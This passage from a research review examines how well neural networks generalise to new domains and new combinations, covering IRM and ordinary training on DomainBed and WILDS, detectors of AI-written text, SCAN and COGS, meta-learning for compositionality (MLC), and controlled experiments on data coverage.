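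| Rule for choosing settings | ERM, Coloured MNIST | IRM, Coloured MNIST | ERM, all seven datasets | IRM, all seven datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images from the training domains | 52.0 | 51.8 | 67.0 | 66.0 |
| Each training domain left out in turn | 34.2 | 36.3 | 63.8 | 62.9 |
| Images from the test domain (oracle) | 58.5 | 70.2 | 68.9 | 69.2 |

No method's average beat that of ordinary training by more than one point under any of the rules. Ordinary training also beat the best published results on four of the datasets. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz attribute this to a larger network, random changes to the training images and careful tuning, and they acknowledge that the other methods might also improve with the same changes.

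IRM keeps its advantage on Coloured MNIST only if the researcher can look at the test domain when choosing settings. When the reversed environment is the test, a classifier that relies on colour scores about 85% on held-out training images, and the best colour-blind classifier scores 75%. Choosing settings by that score therefore favours the classifiers that IRM is supposed to avoid. The low averages in the table have the same cause. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) reports that standard methods do well in the two environments where colour usually agrees with the label and badly in the reversed one. For instance, scores of 73%, 73% and 10% average 52%.

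In the oracle row, IRM's benefit is confined to Coloured MNIST, which Arjovsky and colleagues designed to show that benefit. Across the other six datasets, ordinary training averages 70.7% and IRM averages 69.0%.

### WILDS and a tumour detector at a new hospital

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz questioned whether these datasets were realistic, since anyone who needed to classify cartoons could label some. They suggested medical images from different hospitals as a better test. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) assembled a benchmark from practical shifts like this, including satellite images from different years and regions, photos from wildlife cameras in new places, and online comments about different demographic groups.

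In Camelyon17, the WILDS tumour-detection task that Miller and colleagues used, a network classifies patches of tissue from microscope slides. The training set has 302,436 patches, and the test set has 85,054 from a hospital that contributed nothing to the training set. What counts as a tumour is the same at the new hospital, but stains, scanners and patients can all differ. A network may have learned only what tumours look like under the first hospitals' stains.

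Researchers can choose settings for this task with a separate validation set that is also outside the training distribution. This practical compromise checks a model against an unfamiliar source without using the test hospital. Ye and colleagues used this approach to compare ordinary training with 15 specialised methods. At the new hospital, ordinary training scored 94.7%, IRM scored 95.0%, and the other methods ranged from 91.2% to 95.5%, so the best gained less than a percentage point. The choice among trained networks can matter much more, since Miller and colleagues found a far wider spread at the new hospital among networks that did equally well at the familiar ones.

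After several more years of research in the field, Yu and colleagues wrote in 2025 that current algorithms had still not shown a significant improvement over ordinary training.

### When IRM fails in theory

Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, offer a mathematical explanation for the disappointing results. In their model, each input combines invariant features, whose relation to the label is fixed, with environmental features, whose relation to the label varies between environments. They assume unlimited data from each environment, so any failure is due to the objective rather than a small sample.

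Several unstable cues can add up to one that looks stable. Suppose the cues are background and lighting, with equal noise. In the first training environment, their average strengths as evidence for the right label are 2 and 1, and in the second they are 1 and 2. Each cue varies, but their sum has strength 3 in both environments. IRM's condition therefore permits a classifier that uses the sum, and this classifier makes fewer training errors than one that ignores both cues. In a new environment with strengths of −2 and −1, the sum points to the wrong label. A third training environment with strengths of 1 and 1 would have ruled out this classifier, because no useful weighted sum of the two cues is equally strong in all three.

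Rosenfeld and colleagues analyse inputs that are linear mixtures of the features. They prove that the IRM solution uses only the invariant features if the number of environments exceeds the number of environmental features. If it does not, the best solution under IRM's objective relies on environmental features, except in some degenerate cases. Photographs may have a great many misleading environmental features, and few datasets include that many environments.

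For non-linear mixtures, more training environments help only if they roughly cover the possible environments. The proof places a ball around the average environmental features of each training environment, large enough to contain nearly all of that environment's data. It then constructs a predictor that uses only invariant features inside the balls and all features elsewhere, as ordinary training would. As the number of environmental features grows, the share of training data outside the balls becomes exponentially small, and so does the penalty. But nearly all the data from a sufficiently different test environment fall outside the balls, where the predictor behaves like an ordinarily trained one and can be wrong almost every time if the environmental correlations reverse.

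This existence proof shows that IRM's objective permits the bad predictor, but not that training a real network would produce it. IRM did work with a non-linear network on Coloured MNIST, which has only one misleading cue and two environments.

### Few benchmarks contain a correlation shift

Defenders of these methods can reply that most of the benchmarks test for the wrong kind of shift. IRM is meant for cues whose relation to the label changes, and Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz note that only one of their seven datasets, Coloured MNIST, has domains that alter the relation between image and label. Ye and colleagues trained a network to tell training data from test data, then used its learned features to estimate how much diversity shift and correlation shift each dataset contained. Diversity shift dominates in PACS, Office-Home, Terra Incognita and Camelyon17. Correlation shift dominates in Coloured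 MNIST, NICO (objects in different contexts) and a modified version of CelebA (celebrity portraits). Most of the algorithms they tested beat ordinary training on at most one of these two groups.

Arjovsky and colleagues had anticipated part of this in 2019. When people label a photograph by looking at it, the label depends only on what is in the picture, and labellers in different places mostly agree. The relation between image and label is therefore stable, and ordinary training has a good chance of finding it. They expected invariance to matter more when the label comes from something other than the image, such as when a network must predict a biopsy result from an X-ray.

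The reply explains why IRM gains little on PACS, but it doesn't solve the problem of choosing settings. Ye and colleagues used data from the test domain to choose models for Coloured MNIST and CelebA. Someone deploying a classifier before the correlation reverses has no such data. People who already suspect which cue will fail are best placed to use IRM.

### Pretraining and the later gains

Scores on the DomainBed datasets rose after 2020, but researchers were also starting from much stronger pretrained networks, often CLIP. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) points out that the usual definition of the task requires an unseen test domain but does not address what the pretrained weights may already contain.

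Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2024), in *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?*, measured how much the later methods depend on this head start. Before any fine-tuning, they scored how closely CLIP matched each test image with a caption naming its true class. They then fine-tuned CLIP on the training domains with recent methods and tested it on the held-out domain. Accuracy was close to perfect on images with high initial scores and could be almost zero on images with low ones. A test image's similarity to its nearest neighbour in LAION predicted accuracy much less well.

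They used the scores to split five DomainBed datasets into images that pretraining had already aligned with their labels and images it had not. On the aligned images, some methods beat a model trained on the test domain. Every method did poorly on the rest, where CLIPood, a recent method, did slightly worse than a combination of older ones. This suggests that the newer methods mainly preserve what CLIP had already learned. The results are weaker evidence about novelty, because a low score may mean that an image is ambiguous or mislabelled rather than that its content was missing from pretraining. The split also shares ImageNet-A's bias towards images already known to be hard.

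### Detectors of AI-written text

Detectors of AI-written text constantly meet new topics and new language models. In *Rethinking AI-Generated Text Detection*, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained detectors by ordinary fine-tuning of RoBERTa, a 2019 language model, on each of four benchmarks. On familiar data, these detectors roughly matched or beat the specialised ones that the benchmarks' creators had built or recommended. The table shows the percentage of AI-written texts each detector caught when allowed to wrongly flag 1% of human-written texts.

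| Training benchmark | IntelLabs (peer reviews) | MAGE (ten kinds of text) | FAID (academic writing) | MIRAGE (five kinds of text) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IntelLabs | 99.9 | 3.4 | 34.0 | 26.2 |
| MAGE | 52.9 | 80.1 | 3.8 | 24.2 |
| FAID | 83.2 | 3.5 | 92.4 | 37.5 |
| MIRAGE | 89.1 | 11.9 | 4.2 | 78.4 |

A detector that was nearly perfect on peer reviews caught 3.4% of the AI-written texts in MAGE. Some transfers worked far better, especially to peer reviews, which may be an easier test. Varied training data wasn't enough by itself. The detector trained on MAGE, which covers ten kinds of text from 27 language models, caught only 3.8% of the AI-written texts in FAID. Pooling several benchmarks helped but left a large gap.

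Shen and colleagues also trained on nine of MAGE's ten kinds of text and tested on the tenth, with the same language models throughout. Performance fell less, but the detector confidently labelled most of the human-written texts as machine-made, which is the more harmful mistake for a school checking essays.

A modest amount of data from the new source helped much more than the specialised design did. On a kind of text absent from FAID's training set, FAID's detector correctly classified 62.8% of texts as human, machine-written or mixed, compared with 72.7% for plain RoBERTa. Further fine-tuning on labelled validation examples of the new kind raised RoBERTa's accuracy to 91.5%.

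## New combinations of known words: SCAN and meta-learning

When a detector fails on a new kind of text, it is hard to tell which part of the text was unfamiliar. A small artificial language avoids this problem because the experimenter knows every word and rule and chooses which combinations to leave out of training. Lake and Baroni (2017) built such a language in *Generalization without Systematicity* to test for the human ability to combine a new word with known ones. Someone who learns the verb "to dax" can immediately understand "dax twice" or "sing and dax".

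SCAN has 13 words, and the learner has to translate commands into sequences of actions. There are six actions: WALK, LOOK, RUN, JUMP, LTURN (turn left) and RTURN (turn right). The table gives the main translation rules, where u is "walk", "look", "run" or "jump", and x and y are phrases.

| Phrase | Actions |
|---|---|
| u left | LTURN u |
| u opposite left | LTURN LTURN u |
| u around left | LTURN u, four times in a row |
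| x twice | x x |
| x and y | x y |
| x after y | y x |

"Right" works like "left", and "thrice" adds one more repetition to "twice". In the command "jump opposite left after walk around left", "walk around left" becomes LTURN WALK four times, and "jump opposite left" becomes LTURN LTURN JUMP. "After" means the walking comes first, so the answer is the eight actions for "walk around left" followed by the three for "jump opposite left".

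The verbs and directions in SCAN form 34 basic phrases. Each can stand alone or be followed by "twice" or "thrice", which makes 102 phrases. A command is one of these or two of them joined by "and" or "after", so there are 102 + 2 × 102 × 102 = 20,910 commands.

Lake and Baroni trained recurrent networks on these commands. One network reads the command a word at a time and condenses it into a list of numbers, and another uses the list to produce the actions one by one. They tried 180 variants of this design and trained each five times.

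### The random, length and "jump" splits

A split is a way of dividing the commands between training and test, and the networks' success depended almost entirely on the split.

| Training commands | Test commands | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| A random 80% | The other 20% | 99.8% |
| All that need up to 22 actions | All that need 24 to 48 actions | 20.8% |
| "Turn left" alone, and everything without it | Longer commands with "turn left" | 90.3% |
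| "Jump" alone, and everything without it | Longer commands with "jump" | 1.2% |

On the random split, the networks needed little training data. One network got about 54% of new commands right after training on 2% of all possible commands, and about 93% after training on 4%. But even the 2% sample contained every phrase that the test commands combined, on average eight times each, so the networks only had to join familiar phrases into new pairs.

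The "jump" split is the test closest to "dax". The command "jump" made up about a tenth of the training examples but never appeared as part of a longer command. "Turn left" also appeared only on its own, yet the networks mostly handled it in longer commands. Lake and Baroni's explanation is that LTURN also occurs in the translations of "walk left" and many other commands, so training included examples of how to use it, whereas JUMP occurred only by itself. One network's internal representations fit this account. Its representation of "run" was close to those of "look" and "walk", with similarities of 0.73 and 0.65 out of a possible 1. The closest neighbour of "jump" had a similarity of only 0.15, so the network had not grouped it with the other verbs.

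Lake and Baroni concluded that the networks could not extract rules such as

translate(x twice) = translate(x) translate(x),

where x can stand for anything, including a verb learned a moment ago. Even the successes with "turn left" looked odd. A network that correctly translated "jump right and turn left twice" failed on "jump right and turn left". A small translation experiment pointed the same way. After 1,000 repetitions of "I am daxy" with its French translation, a network could translate only one of eight simple variations, such as "you are daxy".

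### Were the tests fair?

*Compositional generalization in a deep seq2seq model by separating syntax and semantics* (2019) attributes the "jump" failure to real biases in the training set, where "jump" never comes before "twice". The data are therefore consistent with a language in which "jump" is an irregular verb, and real languages have many irregular verbs. This is the two-worlds argument on a small scale. People succeed because they assume that a new verb will behave like the old ones, and the networks may have lacked that assumption rather than the ability to recombine words.

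Lake and Baroni anticipated this objection and added a few longer "jump" commands to the training set. Accuracy on the rest was 38.3% with 8 of them, 77.8% with 16, and 88.4% with 32. The missing assumption can't be the whole explanation, because eight examples are decent evidence that "jump" is regular, and someone who understood "twice" as a rule would not improve this gradually.

*The EOS Decision and Length Extrapolation* (2020) describes a different weakness in the length split. "Walk around left thrice" alone needs 24 actions, so the training set contains no phrase of this form with any of the four verbs. About 80% of the test commands include one, so the split tests a combination absent from training as well as length. Some of the errors also came from ending the output at the wrong point. When Lake and Baroni forced the best network to produce the right number of actions, its accuracy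 rose from 20.8% to 60.2%.

A later paper, *Rearranging the Familiar* (2018), tested recurrent networks on new combinations, such as "jump around right", of words they had already seen in other combinations, and found considerable generalisation. *Compositionality decomposed* (2019), which reviews this work, adds that convolutional networks did better than recurrent ones on SCAN, but that their errors were still unsystematic. A network that had learned one rule but missed another should have failed on every command that used the missing rule.

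### CFQ, COGS and longer training

SCAN has a tiny vocabulary, and its splits depend on hand-picked gaps. CFQ, which Daniel Keysers and colleagues introduced in 2020, pairs questions about films and people with database queries. Its hardest splits keep the individual words and rules about equally common in training and test, while making their combinations as different as possible. COGS pairs English sentences with logical formulas that express their meaning. Of its 21 kinds of test, 18 concern words in new roles and three concern new or more complex sentence structures.

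Some of the early failures were due to the training procedure. Csordás and colleagues (2021) reported in *The Devil is in the Detail* that simple changes, such as training for longer, improve the systematic generalisation of transformers, the type of network behind most language models. When Lake and Baroni later trained an ordinary transformer on COGS for longer, it made errors on only 6.1% of the tests with words in new roles. The same design still failed on 99.3% of the longer "jump" commands in SCAN, although it made no errors on SCAN's ordinary test. A low score from one training procedure is therefore weak evidence about a whole class of networks, but in this case better training didn't fix the failures on the "jump" split.

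### Splitting a command in the prompt

Prompting a pretrained language model was another way to raise the scores. *Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022) gave the model 8 examples of how to split a long command into shorter ones and 14 examples of how to translate commands into actions, instead of training a network on SCAN.

*Compositional Semantic Parsing with Large Language Models* (2022) describes the procedure for "look around right thrice and walk twice". The model first lists the parts: "look right", "look around right", "look around right thrice" and "walk twice". It translates "look right", and the program adds the answer to the prompt so that the model can use it to translate "look around right", and so on. The model writes repetitions in a short Python notation, and a script expands them into the full sequence of actions.

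*A Survey on Large Language Models* (2025) reports that this procedure solved 99.7% of SCAN commands, compared with 16% for ordinary chain-of-thought prompting. Its accuracy was lower with two other language models, at 76.0% and 60.7%.

The experiment shows that a neural network can apply SCAN's rules reliably when each step is small. It does not refute Lake and Baroni's diagnosis, which concerned networks that had to discover the rules from commands and actions alone. Here the researchers demonstrated how to take a command apart, and the script saved the model from having to write out dozens of actions. The model had also learned English beforehand, so it already knew that "jump" is a verb and what "twice" means. The low score for chain of thought suggests that choosing the steps was the difficult part. That choice is much easier in SCAN than in natural questions, because SCAN's grammar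 has only 20 rules and eight examples can illustrate how to undo them.

### One episode of meta-learning

In 2017, Lake and Baroni suggested exposing a network to many learning problems with similar rules, so that it would have to learn what the problems have in common. Lake and Baroni (2023) carried out this idea in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, calling it meta-learning for compositionality (MLC). Each learning problem, or episode, is a miniature language with invented words. The network receives some study examples and must then translate new phrases, or queries, into rows of coloured circles.

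One episode has 14 study examples, including these:

| Phrase | Output |
|---|---|
| dax | yellow |
| fep | red |
| blicket | pink |
| gazzer | green |
| dax wif | yellow yellow yellow |
| blicket zup fep | pink red pink |
| dax kiki blicket | pink yellow |
| blicket wif kiki fep | red pink pink pink |

One can infer from these that "wif" repeats the colour before it three times, "zup" puts the colour on its right between two copies of the colour on its left, and "kiki" swaps whatever is on either side of it. "Gazzer" corresponds to "jump" because it appears only by itself.

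One of the queries is "gazzer zup fep kiki dax wif". The part before "kiki" gives green red green, the part after it gives three yellows, and "kiki" puts the yellows first, so the answer is yellow yellow yellow green red green. No study example has an output this long.

The network is an ordinary transformer with about 1.4 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. It receives the query and all the study examples as one long string, and is trained to produce the right colours. Lake and Baroni trained it on 100,000 episodes, each with its own randomly generated rules for four colour words and three function words. "Dax" might be yellow in one episode and a function in the next, so storing a fixed meaning for it doesn't help. To do well, the network has to infer the meanings from the study examples and combine them. After training, the weights are frozen, and the network has to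 handle a new language using only the examples in its input.

This is much closer to how a language model learns a task from examples in a prompt than to some other forms of meta-learning, in which the network keeps adjusting its weights on each new problem.

### People, MLC and GPT-4

Lake and Baroni taught people the same language. They recruited 30 adults online and excluded five who failed attention checks. The other 25 learned one function at a time from two examples each, and then studied phrases that combined the functions. The examples remained on the screen during the test, so memory didn't limit their performance. The session took 23 minutes on average.

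For comparison, Lake and Baroni tested GPT-4, a leading language model in 2023, on the same ten queries. The paper's *Supplementary Information* gives the details of these tests and the averages over repeated MLC training runs.

| Learner | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| People | 80.7% |
| MLC, average run, depending on version | 92.9–96.8% |
| MLC, best run, most probable answers | 100% |
| MLC, best run, randomly sampled answers | 82.4% |
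| GPT-4, examples sorted by length, all queries together | 58.0% |
| GPT-4, examples sorted by length, one query at a time | 39.0% |
| GPT-4, examples in random order, all queries together | 14.0% |
| Ordinary transformer trained on the 14 examples alone | 0% |

The comparison is uneven, because MLC had trained on 100,000 similar languages, while the people and GPT-4 had not. Still, it shows that an ordinary network can become very good at this task without built-in rules. GPT-4's scores are harder to interpret. Its accuracy fell from 58% to 14% when only the order changed, which one wouldn't expect if it had worked out the rules, but sorting by length also gave some information about how long the answers should be. GPT-4 is also several generations old, so its scores are weak evidence about the best current models.

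When people made mistakes, 24.4% of the time they gave each word one colour, as if "wif" and "kiki" were colour words too. With "kiki", people often kept the colours in the order of the words instead of swapping them. MLC made both kinds of mistake, and the queries that were hard for it tended to be hard for people (a correlation of 0.79 over the ten queries).

Lake and Baroni trained the network to make such mistakes, which makes this resemblance less striking. In a fifth of the training queries, a fraction chosen to match the human error rate, the target answer imitated a human bias instead of following the rules. People and MLC still made these errors in different proportions, with one-colour-per-word answers making up 56.3% of MLC's errors. A conventional program that followed the correct rules but sometimes made the same biased errors predicted people's answers about as well as MLC did.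 The experiment shows that one network can learn both the rules and the biases, but not that human errors arise in the same way.

A further experiment tested for human habits that MLC's training had not covered in the same form. People tend to assume that a new word has a new meaning, but they relax this assumption if they see counterexamples or have many colours to choose from. In these trials, 68.2% of people's answers followed the assumption, compared with 98.0% of MLC's. When Lake and Baroni trained a network directly on people's answers in this experiment, the figure was 68.6%. They conclude that MLC needs training on the kinds of generalisation it will have to make.

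### Changing the meaning of "jump"

Lake and Baroni also applied MLC to SCAN. In most training episodes they shuffled the meanings of the six words "jump", "run", "walk", "look", "left" and "right", and the network had to infer the current meanings from ten study examples. Words such as "twice" and "around" kept their meanings. At test time the six words had their original meanings, and one study example always gave the translation of "jump".

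| Test | Error rate, ordinary transformer | Error rate, MLC |
|---|---|---|
| SCAN, "jump" in longer commands | 99.27% | 0.22% |
| SCAN, "around right" | 51.13% | 0.04% |
| SCAN, "opposite right" | 100% | 0.06% |
| COGS, words in new roles | 6.08% | 0.87% |

The shuffling explains much of the gain. If "jump" takes the place of "walk" in one episode, the training command "walk twice" becomes "jump twice". The network therefore practises commands of the form that the original split leaves out, though the words' meanings change between episodes. This teaches it that any of these words can stand where another does, an assumption the earlier networks may have lacked. The researchers supplied this assumption by choosing which words to shuffle. A child has no such list, although Lake and Baroni point out that a child could plausibly learn the broad classes of words from how people use them.

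MLC's error rate was 100% on SCAN's length split and on the three kinds of COGS test with new sentence structures. Shuffling words does not produce longer commands or deeper sentences, so the network had no practice at either. With the invented words, it correctly answered 77.8% of the queries with longer outputs when it sampled its answers. Those outputs were longer than the ones in that episode's study examples, but no longer than outputs in the training episodes, which had up to eight circles.

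Lake and Baroni themselves describe this limit. A query can differ from the study examples, as long as the episode as a whole resembles the training episodes. MLC therefore improves how a network handles new sentences, but its performance still depends on how similar the type of language is to those used in training.

### Errors inside the training range

In *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy*, Woydt, Wüst and colleagues (2025) examined the 200 episodes that Lake and Baroni had set aside to check the network during training. In 179 of them, the combination of function rules had already occurred in training, ignoring the specific words and colours. A network could therefore do well by recognising a familiar set of rules and working out which word goes with which rule.

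That would still be a useful skill, distinct from memorising answers. Lake and Baroni had also tested 26 rules that never appeared in training, and MLC applied them with over 99% accuracy. But these rules were new arrangements of familiar arguments, at a length that the training rules included.

Woydt and colleagues ran the network ten times on every query and looked at its worst episodes, in which it got only 41%, 52% and 54% right. In the worst one, it confused a word meaning "twice" with one meaning "thrice". The examples illustrated "thrice" several times and "twice" only once, in a phrase that also contained "thrice". In another episode, the researchers wrote their own queries and found that the network grouped the words of a phrase differently depending on the colours.

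These are the worst three of 200 episodes, and average accuracy on such episodes was about 95%. Judging by its file name, the network seems to be the version trained with deliberate human-like errors, so some mistakes are expected. Woydt and colleagues object mainly to the type of mistake. A learner who misunderstands a rule should misapply it the same way each time, and they argue that a successful meta-learner would make only such errors. They want researchers to test several kinds of episode outside the training distribution. They also think that producing an answer in one go is a poor way to learn rules, and that a system should be able to check a guess against the examples and correct it.

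Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, avoided the problem of deliberate errors by testing the version of MLC trained only on correct answers. They kept Lake and Baroni's study examples, generated 100 new queries and tested them with every assignment of words to colours. The network answered 51 of the queries correctly under every assignment, 24 under only some and 25 under none.

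In one failure, a small change to a query that the network could answer reduced accuracy to 46%. With the function words translated into English, the original query has the form "green surround green after green thrice", where green is the colour that the examples show only by itself. The change replaced the first green with a colour that the examples do combine with functions, which should make the query easier, if anything. Accuracy also depended on which colour appeared only by itself, from 16% for yellow to 62% for green, although the assignment of colours is arbitrary.

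Lake replied to them by email that the fixed order of the study examples might be responsible, and suggested shuffling it. Shuffling raised accuracy on this query to 64%, or from 70% to 86% if another way of grouping the words also counts as correct. The fixed order was therefore partly responsible, but sensitivity to order is another weakness, because the order of the examples has no bearing on what the words mean.

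### Repeating something four times

Goodale and Mascarenhas also changed the rule itself, replacing "thrice" with a word that repeats a colour n times, for various n. In MLC's training, every function had produced between two and eight circles, with longer outputs less common. The network could learn new words for repetitions in this range, though less accurately as n approached eight. It could not learn to repeat a colour nine times, or once, which only requires leaving the colour as it is. For rules outside the range, it even failed to copy answers that were among its study examples.

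Lake and Baroni had said that MLC would not automatically handle concepts outside its training distribution, so its failure on rules of length nine is no surprise. Failure within the training range is more damaging. When Goodale and Mascarenhas trained a new network without any rules of length four, it could not reliably learn such a rule afterwards, even though its training included shorter and longer ones. Spreading the training rules evenly over lengths two to eight did not help, and the resulting network struggled to generalise at all.

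The network seems to have learned a collection of particular repetitions. If it had learned a general procedure for repetition, with the number as a variable, a gap at four should hardly matter. Lake and Baroni's 2017 diagnosis of the SCAN networks was similar, except that the missing items here are rules rather than commands. MLC's practice covered many words in many roles, where it generalises very well, but far less variety in the lengths and types of rule.

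Goodale and Mascarenhas also have a more basic objection. Fodor and Pylyshyn asked why minds are systematic, and even perfect performance on a test would not answer that question.

### Whether people learn to combine words

*From Frege to ChatGPT* (Russin, Williams and colleagues, 2024) takes a more favourable view of networks that learn to behave compositionally. It discusses a toy language from the philosopher Gareth Evans, with ten names and ten predicates, which make 100 sentences. One speaker might understand these by combining 20 word meanings, while another might have learned all 100 sentences separately. Both would pass any test on the 100, but after hearing a new name with one predicate, only the first speaker would understand it with the other nine. By this standard, MLC's success with "gazzer" and "jump" is evidence of compositional processing, and nobody had to build the rules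 into the network.

Russin and colleagues add that pretraining a language model can be seen as a kind of meta-learning. A long text often introduces a name, term or convention and then uses it again, so predicting the next word rewards a model for learning from what came earlier. If networks can acquire compositional behaviour from such practice, perhaps people do too. Human compositionality would then result partly from many small learning problems, rather than being a fixed property of the mind from the start.

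Child development offers some support for this. Lake and Baroni note that infants can't compose functions as adults do, that children get better at learning words as they grow, and that mathematics and programming take years of schooling. *The dynamic interplay between in-context and in-weight learning in humans and neural networks* reports that, after meta-learning, a network could handle new combinations of colours and animals, and that it learned better when related examples came in blocks than when they were mixed. People show the same advantage. This similarity is only suggestive, because two learners can share a pattern for different reasons.

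The 25 adults needed no practice on thousands of invented languages, which Goodale and Mascarenhas take as a sign that people already think systematically. This isn't conclusive, because the adults had decades of experience with a real language. Lake and Baroni accept that their training procedure is not a plausible model of childhood, and say that MLC models adult skill rather than how people acquire it. Goodale and Mascarenhas also cite GPT-4's 58% as evidence against the idea that broad training is enough, but GPT-4 is a single old model whose score varied greatly with the question format.

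The repetition experiment is a better test of the proposal. If people learn compositionality from practice, they must learn something more general from it than MLC does. Goodale and Mascarenhas expect anyone who has practised repeating things three and five times to manage four easily. They are probably right, but they did not test this prediction on people.

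## Does more data produce recombination? Controlled experiments

Collecting more web data adds both new combinations and more examples of familiar ones, so the performance of large models rarely shows which of the two matters. Several recent studies separate them with artificial tasks in which the researchers choose every training combination.

Two controlled experiments reach conclusions that look contradictory. *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization* (Redhardt, Akram and Schug, 2025) reports that ordinary networks learn to recombine as data and model size increase. *COGITAO* (Taoudi-Benchekroun, Troyan and colleagues, 2026) reports that networks fail almost completely to recombine, and that neither ten times more data nor larger networks fixes this. To compare these results, it helps to know how many combinations a learner needs in principle, which is easiest to work out when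 the effects of the parts add together.

### How 19 cells can determine 100

Take the grid of ten colours and ten shapes again. Suppose a network turns each image into a list of numbers, or vector, and that the vector for a combination is a colour vector plus a shape vector:

r(colour, shape) = c(colour) + s(shape).

This leaves 20 unknown vectors, and we can choose one of them freely. Adding the same vector to all ten colours and subtracting it from all ten shapes changes none of the sums, so we can set c(red) to zero. If the training set includes red circles, their vector is then s(circle). Subtracting s(circle) from the vector for blue circles gives c(blue), and subtracting c(blue) from the vector for blue squares gives s(square). Each combination that pairs a known colour with a new shape, or a known shape with a new colour, gives one more vector, so 19 combinations chosen this way give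 the other 19. Each of the 100 combinations is then a sum of two known vectors.

The 19 cells only have to be connected, meaning that steps of this kind lead from any colour or shape to any other. They don't have to form a full row and a full column, as the cells did in the earlier example with prices. The grid below, which uses single numbers instead of vectors, shows what happens when the cells aren't connected.

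| | Circle | Square | Star |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 3 | 5 | ? |
| Blue | 4 | 6 | ? |
| Green | ? | ? | 7 |

The five known cells in this three-by-three grid are the minimum needed and include every colour and shape, but they don't determine the other four cells because the green star shares neither its colour nor its shape with any other known cell. Suppose red contributes 1, blue 2, circle 2 and square 4, and the green star is worth 7. If green contributes 1 and star 6, a red star is worth 7. If green contributes 5 and star 2, a red star is worth 3. Both versions fit all five known cells, so a million more pictures of those cells would not determine the value of a red star, but a single green circle would. If the green circle is worth 4, then green contributes 2, star contributes 5, and a red star is worth 6.

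A different failure occurs when the parts interact, as with the earlier surcharge on red stars. If a red star is worth 9, the learner still predicts 6. It can detect an interaction among cells it has seen, because addition requires the two diagonals of the four top-left cells to have equal sums, as in 3 + 6 = 5 + 4. If the blue square were worth 8, no set of contributions would fit all four cells. This would show that addition was the wrong rule, but not which rule to use for red stars.

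Recognising a colour and a shape from their sum takes more than this. In the completed grid, 6 could mean a blue square, a green square or a red star. The vectors must be long and varied enough that each sum splits into a colour and a shape in only one way. Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025), in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, prove that under this condition two training combinations per value are enough for a simple classifier to get every unseen combination right. In a ten-by-ten grid, their arrangement uses 20 cells that form a closed loop, one more than necessary. (Their proof treats the 20 equations as independent. One is actually redundant, but the proof also assumes that the vectors for each property sum to zero, which settles the free choice.)

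The theorem assumes that the network produces additive vectors, even for combinations absent from its training data. Experiments are needed to test whether training leads to such vectors.

### More images or more combinations

Uselis and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 to name two properties of each image, such as a digit and its colour. Each property has n possible values, such as ten digits and ten colours. Each value appears in training with k values of the other property, so training covers n × k of the n² combinations. They set up the experiments to favour the model, for example by choosing the point in training where its accuracy on the unseen combinations was highest.

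With n = 3 and k = 2, the network trained on six of the nine combinations and got nearly all of those right. Its accuracy on the other three fell by 27–95%, although in every dataset accuracy on at least one of the two properties fell much less. For coloured digits, accuracy at naming the digit fell by about 78%, to below the one in three expected from guessing. This is probably because each colour had appeared in training with two of the digits but never with the third, which was always the right answer in the test. A network that used colour as a clue would therefore have ruled out the right digit.

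Training on up to four times as many images left the drop on unseen combinations at 60–80%. But this experiment used k = 1, meaning each value appeared with only one partner, so no number of images could have shown which property a label referred to. A repetition on photographs of real objects, with six connected combinations out of nine, is better evidence, and extra images of the same combinations brought no improvement there either.

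Training on more combinations improved accuracy on unseen ones. With 60,000 images of coloured digits, accuracy on unseen combinations was 66.0% when training covered 40% of the possible combinations and 95.1% when it covered 80%. A transformer scored 71.0% and 94.5%. On a harder set of irregular shapes, accuracy was only 80.1% even when each value had appeared with 13 of its 14 possible partners.

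Sethi, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?*, found much the same in models that generate images rather than recognise them. A diffusion model generates an image by starting from random noise and removing the noise step by step. They trained diffusion models to generate four shapes in eight colours, and kept the total number of images at 5,000, 10,000 or 15,000 while changing how many of the 32 combinations those images covered. Covering more combinations raised accuracy on the missing ones, even though each combination in training then had fewer images. Adding images without covering more combinations gave no consistent gain.

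They then varied the size of the grid, using about 15,000 images each time. Accuracy on missing combinations was near 40% when each shape had appeared with two colours on average, between 59% and 100% with four colours, and 100% with six or more. If accuracy depends on the number of partners, the necessary share of combinations shrinks as the grid grows, since six colours are 75% of eight but only 6% of a hundred. This would help models trained on large datasets, which can never cover most combinations. But the largest grid had only 16 colours, and Uselis and colleagues' results with irregular shapes show that some properties need far more than six partners.

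Higher coverage did not help with every pair of skills. When the model had to draw a certain number of a certain shape, it got the shape right in only 10.0% of the combinations missing from training at 75% coverage, slightly less than at 25%. In most of its drawings, objects touched and merged. Shape and number may interact, because the space that several objects need depends on their shape.

A value outside the training range is a bigger problem than a missing combination, because the training data contains no examples of that value at all. Models trained on circles with a radius of 5 to 20 pixels could draw circles with radii up to about 4 pixels above that range and 2 below it, and increasing the training set from 10,000 to 80,000 images did not extend these limits. When Sethi and colleagues asked for a position outside the training range, accuracy on familiar sizes fell from nearly 100%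 to 8.9%, so the model had not learned size and position as independent parts.

### Additive vectors in trained networks

Uselis and colleagues also measured how additive their networks' vectors were, meaning how closely the sum of two average vectors, one for each property, matched the vector of an image. When training included less than about 10% of combinations, the networks relied on misleading features and scored at chance on unseen combinations. Between 25% and 75%, a simple classifier trained on examples of *all* combinations could identify both properties perfectly from the vectors, but the networks' accuracy on unseen combinations was only 60–80%. Above 75%, the vectors became strongly additive, and accuracy passed 90% on most datasets.

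Under the theorem, two partners per value are enough for a network whose vectors are already additive, but these networks became strongly additive only after training on three-quarters of the grid. Additivity therefore helps explain why they got the remaining quarter right, but it doesn't provide a way to train on less data.

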